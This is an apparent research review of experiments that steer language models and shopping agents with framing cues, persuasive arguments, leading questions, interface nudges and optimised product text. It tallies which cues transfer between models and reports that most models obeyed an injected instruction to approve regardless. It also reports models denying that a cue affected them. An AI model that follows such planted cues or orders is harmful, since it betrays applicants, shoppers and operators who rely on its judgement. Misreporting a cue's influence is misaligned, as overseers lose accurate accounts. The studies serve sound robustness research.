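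*Who Flips?* gives an example of how models can be manipulated. The researchers sometimes told a model, truthfully, that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This raised flip rates by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, even though the argument was the same. A model might have some reason to trust its own earlier reasoning, but it had written this argument under instructions to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers didn't tell it that.

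Skilful advocacy is harder to classify. A good advocate finds points that others miss and explains them clearly, which helps a judge see their force. Any system that listens to arguments will therefore give better advocates some advantage. Suttle and Lillis don't name a correct level of persuadability. They say that what counts as excessive is a political question that depends partly on how a justice system should treat people who argue less well. Still, a system is hard to defend if a party's chance of winning can change by 81 points when the advocates swap sides.

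If an argument raises a decisive point that one model missed, other models ought to respond to it too. Transfer is a flaw when it comes from a shared preference for a certain kind of writing. Human judges differ in their tastes, so a party whose style puts off one judge may do better before another. If models from several developers share a preference, a party whose style doesn't match it is at a disadvantage before all of them, and an appeal to a different model offers less protection. A human reviewer might not notice the problem, since the two law graduates didn't single out the advocate that the models favored least.

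Access to the same advocate would remove much of the inequality in court, where each side can answer the other, but would reduce it less in decisions where only one side makes a case. When a bank uses a model to assess a loan application, for example, the model reads the applicant's case for the loan, and usually nobody writes a case against the loan.

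## Do tipping framings carry over from one kind of decision to another?

Some framings carry over, but an attacker couldn't count on it. Showing a model earlier choices that all favoured one side shifted both its decisions about whom to save and its answers to questions about stereotypes, and turning on reasoning strengthened the effect on both tasks. A claim about what most people prefer often backfired on one of those tasks but almost never on the other. Emotional stories barely affected decisions that clear rules had settled.

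### The same cue, pointed both ways

Blandfort and colleagues ran the fullest test. They gave a model three versions of each choice: one with no cue, one with a cue favouring option A, and one with a matching cue favouring option B. Comparing each cued version with the plain one shows how much the cue shifts the model's choices in each direction, and so whether it works equally well for both options.

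They used seven kinds of cue. Five were single sentences claiming that the user preferred an option, that choosing it would make the user happy, that people in a survey favoured it, that the user had vaguely heard something of the kind, or that a good assistant would choose it. A role-play cue told the model that it belonged to one of the groups or had a certain trait. *Few-shot examples* showed it three earlier choices that all went the same way.

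They tested five models, with and without reasoning: GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models faced three tasks:

- In moral triage, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had between one and ten members.
- BBQ is a test of social bias. One question describes a grandmother and her grandson trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, but the researchers removed the "unknown" option, so the model had to pick someone. They used questions about age and income.
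- DailyDilemmas contains everyday dilemmas, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. Here the cue named a value, such as courage, and the model had to work out which option it supported.

| Task | Average shift (95% interval) | Drift with no cue | Average push, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral triage | 15.0 points (12.6–17.9) | 1.1 points | 1.09 |
| BBQ | 17.7 points (15.8–20.1) | 1.7 points | 0.89 |
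| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points (9.9–14.8) | 2.5 points | 0.60 |

These averages ignore direction, so a framing that backfires also counts as a shift. The shifts are five to fourteen times as large as the drift, though for triage and BBQ the researchers measured drift only without reasoning.

A second control tested whether the content of the cue mattered. On the triage task, the researchers replaced four of the cues with irrelevant sentences of the same form, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. In most of the model settings they tried, the real cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. The exception was Llama without reasoning, where the jazz survey moved choices by about 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.6 for the survey about whom to save. Merely mentioning a group may be enough to shift that model's choices.

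### Which cues worked on both triage and BBQ

The table gives each cue's average push, whatever its direction, and the share of its statistically significant effects that backfired.

| Cue | Push, triage | Push, BBQ | Backfires, triage | Backfires, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | 1.51 | 1.25 | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Role-play | 1.52 | 0.26 | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| User would be happy | 1.11 | 1.23 | 8.1% | 20.7% |
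| User's preference | 1.11 | 0.71 | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| A good assistant would | 1.08 | 1.24 | 31.4% | 14.3% |
| Survey | 0.70 | 0.87 | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| Vague hearsay | 0.53 | 0.70 | 37.5% | 21.2% |

Across the seven cues, a cue's strength on triage has almost no correlation with its strength on BBQ, mainly because of role-play. Telling a model that it is a poor person strongly affected whom it saved but hardly affected whom it thought forgetful, perhaps because an identity gives the model a reason to take sides but no information about a stranger. Without role-play, the correlation is about 0.7, though that is based on only six cues.

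Few-shot examples were the most dependable cue across these two tasks, especially with reasoning on. Reasoning increased their average push by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. It weakened the social-pressure cues (the user's preference, the user's happiness and role-play) by an average of 65% on triage and by 5% to 26% on BBQ. The other three cues weakened on triage but grew stronger on BBQ.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. They tended to dismiss a user's wishes as pressure but to treat the examples as clues to a hidden rule. After seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok looked for a theory that would make right-handed people worth more. Because every triage example saved the smaller group, some models at times wrongly concluded that the rule was to save fewer people.

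The effect of the examples is less certain for Qwen. With reasoning on, Qwen gave no valid answer in 61% of trials when the examples favoured the rich and in 15% when they favoured the poor. Choice rates count only valid answers, so part of the apparent effect may come from which questions Qwen failed to answer.

The pattern also didn't extend clearly to DailyDilemmas, where the user's preference and happiness were the strongest cues, few-shot examples had less effect than on triage, and reasoning didn't clearly reduce the average push. Many attackers would also find few-shot examples hard to use. In the triage test, the examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, which someone who only writes a loan application or a product listing normally can't add.

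### Backfires depend on the model and the task

Backfires made up 17.7% of significant effects on triage, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. GPT-5.2 accounts for much of this. Without reasoning, 75% of its significant effects on triage and 73% on BBQ went the wrong way, compared with 3% and 2% for DeepSeek. The results for each model imply that GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning, produced 35 of the 84 backfires on triage and 35 of the 41 on BBQ. (Those 41 come to 11.9% of significant effects, slightly more than the headline figure.)

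Cues often backfired on GPT-5.2 in both triage and BBQ, but the other models' backfires mostly didn't carry over from triage to BBQ. Excluding GPT-5.2, the backfire rate fell from about 12% on triage to 2% on BBQ. For Llama without reasoning, it fell from 25% to zero. An attacker who developed a cue on DeepSeek and used it on GPT-5.2 would often help the other side on either task.

GPT-5.2's backfires nearly disappeared on DailyDilemmas, where the only significant one came from Grok. This may be because the cues there named values instead of groups of people. Models whose choices backfired in triage often wrote about fairness and discrimination, so they may have been correcting for what they saw as a push to discriminate. A cue in favour of patience wouldn't look like such a push.

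Two cues of the same type can give a model quite different reasons depending on the question, even when they look almost identical. In triage, the survey cue reported whom people would rather save, and in BBQ it reported whom respondents had picked in similar scenes. The BBQ question of who felt uncomfortable with a phone has a factual answer, so other people's guesses are at least weak evidence about it. Whom to save is not a question of fact, and a model has good reason to resist a popular prejudice about it.

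Some cues backfire consistently enough to exploit. The researchers phrased the user's preference in eleven ways and tested each on choices between saving young and old people. With no cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young 57% of the time. That rose to between 79% and 94% when the user preferred the young. It also rose when the user preferred the old, to between 63% and 78%. Grok was less predictable, saving the young 90% of the time with no cue and between 73% and 94% when the user preferred the old, so some phrasings worked and others backfired.

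Asking a model whether a cue affected it is unlikely to help an operator. Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek this after the models had made their choices. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model named the cue and denied that it had made a difference. The researchers treat these denials as inconsistent with the model's behavior, but many may be true. If a cue lowers a choice rate from 42% to 26%, most of the answers could have been the same without it.

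### An even score can hide a lean

The audit also found that conditions that look neutral can respond unequally to opposite cues. Blandfort and colleagues call a condition neutral if its choice rate without a cue is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. In 44.4% of the neutral conditions on triage and 39.3% of those on BBQ, the two opposite cues shifted choices by significantly different amounts. Correcting for the number of tests lowers these shares to 43.0% and 28.6%. On DailyDilemmas, the share is only 8.8% before correction and 3.4% after. The BBQ estimate comes from only 28 conditions, so the uncorrected share could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

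With no cue, Grok without reasoning saved men and women about equally often. Telling the model it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time. An attacker who saw only the even split could not tell which group was easier to tip the model toward.

However, the decisions in a neutral condition are not necessarily close calls. With reasoning on, models chose the larger group in 97% of triage decisions. Each kind of person was in the larger group equally often, so this preference alone would produce an average near 50%. When the researchers reran the uncued questions without reasoning, the majority answer to a comparison changed only 1.8% of the time on triage and 4.1% on BBQ, compared with about half the time expected if the choices were even.

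Adding one sentence moved DeepSeek's average from 47% to either 2% or 95%. The 47% is an average over 125 questions, and DeepSeek probably answered most of them fairly consistently before the sentence was added. Moving a single question from 95% to 2% takes a log-odds shift of almost −7, far larger than the −3.8 implied by the average. A strong cue can therefore reverse decisions that were never close if the model is easily influenced.

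### Which side is easier to push?

Whether models were easier to push toward or away from the option they already leaned to differed between tasks. On BBQ and DailyDilemmas, they were generally easier to push away from their initial preference (correlations of −0.37 and −0.36), but on triage they were easier to push further toward it (+0.26). These results don't support a single rule that would let an attacker judge from a few uncued answers which way a model is easier to push.

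On BBQ questions that attach an unflattering description to someone rich or poor, models picked the poorer person 68% of the time. Cues toward the richer person cut that to 49%, while cues toward the poorer person raised it only to 71%. The stereotype was therefore easier to weaken than to strengthen, which is welcome. In triage, models saved the poor over the rich about 75% of the time, and were easier to push further toward the poor than back toward the rich. Cues against a model's existing preference backfired there in 26.1% of significant cases, compared with 13.1% for cues that agreed with it.

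The change of sign is weak evidence. The measure of asymmetry adds the log-odds under the two cues and subtracts twice the log-odds with no cue. If cues tend to override a model's preference instead of adding to it, the correlation will be negative whatever the subject. The triage result comes from only five pairs of groups, and wealth alone could account for much of it. On DailyDilemmas, a related calculation in the paper's appendix gives a correlation of 0.07.

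### Do clear rules remove the close call?

Blandfort and colleagues also ran a small pilot on GPT-5.2 without reasoning, using more realistic decisions. In one, the model had to choose which patients to treat first after a disaster. It picked those who arrived by private ambulance 53% of the time and those who came on foot 47%. A note that the head of emergency medicine preferred the ambulance patients cut their share to 12%. A note in favor of the patients on foot raised theirs to 81%, so both notes helped the patients on foot. The prompt contained no rules for deciding whom to treat first.

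In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) found almost no change in decisions that did have rules. They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency care, each with a correct answer. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the minimum is 680, so the model should refuse. They added either a distressing personal story or a neutral passage of similar length to each case, and gave both versions to eight models, 20 times each at temperature 0.7.

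The stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Paired answers differed 2.9% of the time, about equally in both directions. The models did respond to what they read, since they gave the new correct answer 82% of the time when the researchers changed the decisive fact. On two of the grade appeals, however, they did so only 44% and 55% of the time.

The stories had no clear effect even when the models weren't told to ignore them. With the clauses against personal stories removed and the story placed among the facts of the case, the shift was 2.4 points, which could have been chance (interval −1.1 to 5.8). But the thresholds stayed in place, so these were still clear cases.

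That matters because an ordinary push barely shows on a clear case. A small push d changes a choice rate by roughly

d × p(1 − p)

If a model chooses an option with probability p, the noise floor, the rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree, is 2p(1 − p). Half of the 2.9% disagreement rate therefore estimates the average of p(1 − p). A push of 0.6 in log-odds would move an even call by about 15 points but these decisions by only 0.9 points on average, which is within the reported interval. So the experiment can't distinguish a story that has no influence from one that would tip a close call. Clear rules may protect decisions mainly by making them one-sided.

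Chun and Elkins describe the effect as about a hundred times smaller than framing effects in people. They took the human figures from other experiments and didn't test people on these nine cases, so some of the gap may come from differences in how close the decisions were.

The follow-up tests used cases that were closer calls, but the results were inconclusive. Across three cases with ambiguous criteria, the shift was 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1). This result would rule out a push of 0.6 if the models had been evenly split on all three, but cases that seem ambiguous to people are often clear to a model. In the one case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to 17.9). That interval is compatible with no effect or with a push of about 0.75 on an even call.

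An extension to five immigration cases found a small effect of 0.8 points (interval 0.4 to 1.1), which reached 6.1 points in Llama-3-8B. In the asylum case, which depended on whether the person had applied in time, stories describing torture and persecution didn't change any model's approval rate.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write more persuasive stories, which moved approvals by 0.6 points (interval −3.6 to 4.8). They report a flip rate of 43% in this test, which seems more likely to come from mistakenly pairing answers from different cases than from real instability. Three of the nine cases should end favourably, so pairing answers from different cases at random would produce a flip rate of 44%.

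Clear rules gave much less protection against a direct order. Seven of the eight models complied with an added instruction to approve regardless, and approvals rose by 51 points.

### Gains, losses and the option of saying "uncertain"

A 60% chance of success is also a 40% chance of failure, so advice shouldn't depend on which number a user mentions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) tested whether it does, using 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and consumer law. Each came with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, stated as a gain, as a loss or neutrally. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

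Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but turned a yes into a no, or the reverse, in only 0.6%. Nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 comparisons, the answer was "uncertain" under the gain wording and "no" under the loss wording. In another 681, it was "yes" under the gain wording and "uncertain" under the loss wording. These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, so when the answer changed, the advice was nearly always more cautious under the loss wording.

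This is one of the better examples of a framing that works on several models. The share of changed answers ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%. All seven models also rated the same action as riskier, on average, under the loss wording. These percentages combine the four fields, so they don't show whether the effect is equally strong in each.

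Chance doesn't seem to be the main reason answers changed. In a smaller test on three models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed templates with conversational wording, and answers to the gain and loss versions differed much more often than answers to repeats of the same version. Converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%.

The gain wording turned "uncertain" into "yes" in about 10% of comparisons, which would help someone who needs a yes, such as the seller of a risky investment. The wording could matter more in a system that allows only yes or no, because many of a model's close calls are probably among the cases it calls uncertain. The study didn't test that.

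Closeness doesn't obviously explain how the effect varied with the odds. The loss wording raised models' risk ratings most when the chance of success was 20% (by 0.54 points on a five-point scale), and the increase shrank steadily to 0.11 points at 80%. If closeness were the cause, the effect should peak where the models were most undecided. Instead, it grew with the stated chance of failure, as if an 80% chance of failing sounded worse than a 20% chance of succeeding. Decisions may behave differently from risk ratings, though.

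### Leading questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics

A user can also frame a decision by suggesting the answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built the FramingQA test from 756 cases (294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 robot simulations). In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must decide what kind of legal issue this is. The question might name the right category or a wrong one, add a selected fact pointing toward one of them, or do both. Many questions also had a negated form.

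This produced 54,756 questions, which the researchers put to nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They report that models could have high average accuracy and still score near zero on strict accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model gets every version right.

Strict accuracy can be near zero without a framing effect, though. The cases about types of legal issue have around 64 yes/no versions each. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 right in only about 4% of cases. The design allows researchers to calculate a fairer measure, the difference in accuracy between questions that suggest the right answer and questions that suggest a wrong one.

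Some of the inconsistency may also be unrelated to the suggested category. In the worked example from Kim and colleagues, the model answers "yes" when asked whether the case is a courts question and "yes" again when asked to confirm that it isn't. A model that favors the word "yes" would give the same answers, as Huang's work on answer order and wording suggests. The strict scores therefore show that models from four families answer inconsistently in several fields, but not that the same leading question sways them in each field.

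### Famous experiments with unfamiliar content

A framing that works on a textbook problem may work because the model has read about the experiment. To test for this, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran each classic experiment both in its textbook version and with invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which line matches another in length after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third go along with the group. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but when the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% of trials with invented symbols. Two Llama models conformed in fewer than 1% of trials either way.

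With an added sentence describing it as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of the named trials with lines but only 3.8% of those with symbols. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% with lines and 85.8% with symbols. Much of Llama's conformity therefore depended on the familiar textbook lines, and testing only with lines would have greatly overstated how well the effect carries over. These results are weak evidence about close calls because the correct line is obvious, and a group's opinion might matter more when the answer isn't.

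On gpt-oss-120B, the only model Bose tested for gain-loss framing, the framing also had an effect only when the prompt named the experiment. In the classic version, the choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone changes when the options are described in terms of deaths. Naming the experiment seems to have been necessary, but familiar content was not the source of the effect, which was larger with an invented logistics failure than with the textbook disease.

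This seems to conflict with the advice study, where all seven models responded to gain and loss wording without any label. The tasks may explain the difference. Bose's model had to choose between a sure thing and a gamble, whereas the models giving advice could answer "uncertain" and rarely switched between yes and no. Gain-loss wording may more easily change how firmly a model commits than which option it picks. Since the two studies used different models, this is only a possibility.

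### How much does closeness explain?

How close choices start to an even split explains part of the difference between tasks. If every choice had started at an even split, Blandfort and colleagues' average pushes of 1.09 on triage, 0.89 on BBQ and 0.60 on DailyDilemmas would have moved choice rates by about 25, 21 and 15 points. The actual averages were 15, 18 and 12. Cues therefore pushed harder on triage than on BBQ but moved fewer choices, as one would expect if more triage decisions started far from even. The calculation is rough because it applies the formula to averages.

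Bose found a sharper contrast when testing *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. An anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities but an almost total effect on its estimates of invented ones, about which the model had no other information. That situation resembles a close call, and it may also help explain why wrong arguments flipped more answers in ethics than in elementary mathematics. But Bose notes that following the only number available can be reasonable, so this isn't clear evidence of bias.

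How close a decision is can't explain why a cue helps one side on triage and the other on BBQ, or why GPT-5.2 moved away from cues that DeepSeek followed, because a push in a given direction moves every decision that way, whatever its margin. The strength of the initial preference explained at most 17% of the variation in how lopsided the two pushes were, and only 7% to 12% within any one task. These differences seem to come from what the cue means in a particular question and how the model treats that kind of message.

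To separate the effect of the kind of decision from the effect of how evenly split the choices already were, researchers could ask each question many times without a cue, match questions from different tasks that have the same choice rate, and compare how the cue shifts the choices. If, among evenly split questions, a survey still moved choices toward the side it favored on BBQ and away from that side on triage, the kind of decision would have to be the cause.

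## Do the same nudges steer different shopping agents?

Many of the same nudges steer different shopping agents, though not equally strongly. In two closely related experiments, a label claiming high customer satisfaction moved all nine agents toward the labelled product. Preselecting a product also worked on all of them, except for one model when its reasoning was on. Rewritten product descriptions were less reliable and could help a product with one agent but hurt it with another.

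A *nudge* is a change in how a page presents options that steers the choice without removing any of them. In a shopping test, unlike a questionnaire, the agent has to open pages, click on products and confirm a purchase. This lets researchers test features that a written question can't easily reproduce, such as a box that is already ticked. The seller controls only part of the page, since the platform usually decides which badges and preselected items appear. Because one page reaches many agents, a seller can profit from wording that works on average, even if it fails on some of them.

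### Why pairs of similar products make a clean test

Suppose an agent chooses product A over product B with probability q when nothing pushes it. Researchers make A the target of the nudge in half the runs and B in the other half. Without a nudge, the expected choice rate for the target is

½q + ½(1 − q) = 50%

whatever q is. If they also randomise the products' positions, any reliable departure from 50% must come from the nudge.

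The design also limits how much of the result could come from the agent already preferring one product. If the agent chooses the target at an average rate r across the two products, it must choose the less popular one at least 2r − 1 of the time when that one is the target, because the rate for the other can't exceed 100%. An average of 97.5% therefore means the agent chose even the less popular product at least 95% of the time when nudged toward it.

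### A preselected product and a satisfaction label

Halimeh and colleagues used this design with their 3,600 simulated shoppers. Each shopper bought six groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products in every category. A third saw a plain shop, a third found one product of each pair already selected, and a third saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The table gives the estimated rate at which each model chose the nudged product, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high.

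| Model | Preselected, off | Preselected, high | Label, off | Label, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| All six | 92% | 86% | 96% | 98% |

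The label figures for Gemini follow from the published coefficients. Most of the estimates describe a typical shopper, so the raw averages for the GPT and Gemini models are probably a few percentage points closer to 50% than these estimates.

Across the six models, reasoning reduced preselection's push from about 2.5 to 1.9 in log-odds and increased the label's push from 3.3 to 3.9. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges affect agents rather than making them more robust. The change could also be read more favourably, because customer satisfaction carries information about quality and a preselected box doesn't. The agents otherwise had only a picture and a short description of each product, so a careful shopper in their position would ignore the box and give some weight to the label. But the agents had no way to check the label, and a shop may have its own reasons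 for displaying one.

Turning reasoning off also affected the models differently. In a preliminary test of counting letters in real and invented words, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 32.6% with reasoning off to 96.0% with it on. The two Claude models scored 100% with either setting, because they usually spelled out the words in their visible answers even with reasoning off. The setting may therefore have made little difference to how Claude chose groceries.

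### Agents that choose without writing

*Nudging Decision Models* adapts the experiment to three decision models, which score options instead of writing text. At each step, the agent received the page's text and a list of things it could click, and clicked the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Preselected | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |
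| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |

These rates are all well above the roughly even split without a nudge, so both nudges worked on both kinds of system. The decision models followed the preselection more often than the label, while the text-writing models as a group followed the label more often.

The researchers explain this with the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They expect a preselected option to influence mainly fast thinking, and information about other customers to influence mainly slow thinking. If that is right, text-writing models should also follow the preselection more often with reasoning off than with it on. As a group they followed it less often (92% with reasoning off, 96% with it on), although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 did follow it more often with reasoning off.

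Another possible explanation is how the decision models used the shop. In a plain shop, the agent has to pick one of two products. When one is already selected, the agent can move on to the next category, so it may keep that product without comparing the two.

The rates are also hard to compare. The decision models always took the likeliest option, which exaggerates slight preferences just as a temperature of 0 does. The researchers add that the task text and software differed slightly between the two experiments, and they don't yet compare the two kinds of agent directly.

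### Which sales messages moved which models?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of nudges on 17 models. The agent visited two product pages in an online shop and put one product in the cart. Sometimes one page carried one of ten short messages, such as a review site's endorsement, a best-seller claim, a free-shipping offer or a warning that the product couldn't be returned.

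The researchers first used pairs of products with similar ratings and prices, then new pairs with identical ratings, and finally those same new pairs with identical prices too. The table shows how many percentage points more often agents chose the product the message favoured than the other one. A gap of 50 points means they chose the favoured product 75% of the time.

| Model | Similar pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
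|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 32.3 |

When ratings and prices were equal, the messages had a significant effect in the intended direction on 14 of the 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano was an exception because it chose the first product it saw about 96% of the time, so a message could change few of its choices.

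The review-site endorsement had the largest average effect, followed by a buy-one-get-one-free offer and the best-seller claim. Some of these effects are reasonable, since two products for the price of one can be a better deal and a ban on returns makes a product worse. But with everything else matched, the buy-one-get-one-free offer shifted choices by 49 points even for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, which few people need two of, compared with 58 points for consumables.

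The effect of the same message could also depend heavily on what the agent knew about its user. In tests on six models, the messages had nearly no effect when the agent read that the user distrusted expert recommendations, but agents followed the messages almost every time when the user valued such recommendations. A seller normally can't see what an agent has been told about its user, so a message that works in private tests may fail with real customers.

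### Badges carry over better than positions

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied features that the platform controls. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose from a page of eight products while the researchers randomly varied the positions, badges, prices and ratings. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the rate from 10% to between 8% and 9% with all three.

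The effects of position transferred less well between agents. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. A preview version of the same Gemini model had favoured the bottom row, so a seller or platform relying on results from the preview would have predicted the wrong row for the final release.

### When one product is clearly better

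Cherep and colleagues' last matching step is a good test of whether close calls are easier to tip, because it removed the price difference and kept the same product pairs and messages. The average effect of the messages rose from 20 to 32 points.

For o3, the log-odds formula accounts for nearly all of the change. With equal prices, o3 chose the favoured product about 74% of the time, which corresponds to a push of about 1.06 in log-odds. With unequal prices, it chose the cheaper product about 92% of the time, a margin of about 2.4. Applying the same push to products with that advantage or disadvantage predicts an average gap of 18 points, and the measured gap was 18.7. The formula does worse for GPT-4o, predicting a gap of about 50 points when the measured gap was 34. It assumes the same margin for every pair of products, so an exact match would be surprising.

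A small test with three products instead of two gave similar results. Having the highest rating raised a product's choice rate by 74 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while the messages raised it by 5 to 25.

However, an agent may not treat a better product as clearly better. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 points higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, not far below the 87.5% expected from random choice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. When one product was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. Agents made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%. So sellers can't assume that a slightly better offer is safe from a competitor's nudge.

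### Are agents easier to nudge than people?

For the web-shop experiment, Cherep and colleagues also had 30 people each make 50 choices between the original pairs. Averaged over ratings, prices, viewing order and messages, people were less sensitive than every model. But for messages alone, people chose the favoured product 9.9 points more often, a larger shift than nine of the 17 models showed. The researchers didn't test people on the matched pairs, where the agents responded most.

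The comparison is also between 30 people with different tastes and one model asked many times. If some people strongly prefer one pair of headphones and others strongly prefer another, a message will change few of their choices. An agent with no taste of its own is more likely to find the same choice a close call.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared people with eight older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, in a game where players choose among baskets of prizes and can spend points to reveal some of the hidden contents. When the game offered one basket as the default, people took it 88% of the time and the models 89% to 100%. People followed a suggestion made at the start 37% of the time, and the models 62% to 99%. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only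 13% of the time and o3-mini 15%. A nudge that works on a model at one point in a task may therefore fail at another.

Following a nudge often increased earnings. The default basket held the most prizes, and having a default raised GPT-4o mini's average earnings from 143 points to 180 and people's from 161 to 175. But the early suggestions pointed to a random basket, and GPT-4o's average fell from 171 points without them to below 159 with them. In another version of the game, one type of prize was cheaper to reveal. People were less likely to check that type first when another prize mattered more, while all eight models kept following the nudge more than people did.

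Halimeh and colleagues likewise report that the agents in their grocery experiment responded more strongly than the people in the original study. On the whole, the evidence suggests that many agents are easier to steer than people, but how much easier depends on the nudge and on how close the choice is.

### Does a description written for one agent work on another?

Sellers can have a model rewrite the whole product description instead of using a short message. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, asked seven models to rewrite descriptions to make an AI system rank the product higher. They then gave the same rewrites to five ranking models, each of which ordered ten products for 2,000 shopping requests. The table shows how many places the product rose on average for five of the seven rewriting models.

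| Rewritten by | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +1.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.35 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |

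Rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama helped with every ranking model, while those by GPT-4o-mini hurt with every one. Claude's rewrites helped with four models and hurt with GPT-5. A seller using Claude's rewrites would still gain on average unless more than about four in five shoppers used GPT-5.

Five models each acted as both writer and ranker. After adjusting for how well each model wrote and how easily each ranker moved, rewrites rose only about 0.1 places more when the ranker was the model that had written them. A seller therefore gains little by matching the writer to the agent. But the writers had only a one-sentence instruction and no feedback from any ranking model, so these results show how widely a general rewrite works and leave open whether text tuned to one agent would transfer to others.

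Bagga and colleagues also used an automated search to improve the instruction and describe the resulting strategy as shared and transferable. The search tested each version on several ranking models at once, so only results on models left out of the search could confirm this claim.

Allouah and colleagues tuned product descriptions to particular shopping agents. They gave a seller's model the page and each product's share of an agent's purchases, and the model rewrote one description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, while the most successful one raised the product's share by 23.6 points. The researchers tested each description only on the agent it was written for.

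*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tests transfer more directly. The researchers optimised product text on GPT-4o and gave it unchanged to Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Text from a string-based method lost only a little of its effect. Text in the style of reasoning or customer reviews lost more but still performed fairly well. This is the opposite of what we would expect if meaning transferred between models better than exact wording. However, the test covered only home and kitchen products and one source model.

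Sellers may already be writing for AI agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) compares earlier and later Etsy listings by measuring how much each listing's text helps to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. The results for three models were much more alike in the later period. The researchers consider this consistent with sellers optimising their text for such agents, but sellers who used chatbots to write their listings might have produced the same pattern without trying to influence agents.

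## How many times must an attacker ask before a close call goes their way?

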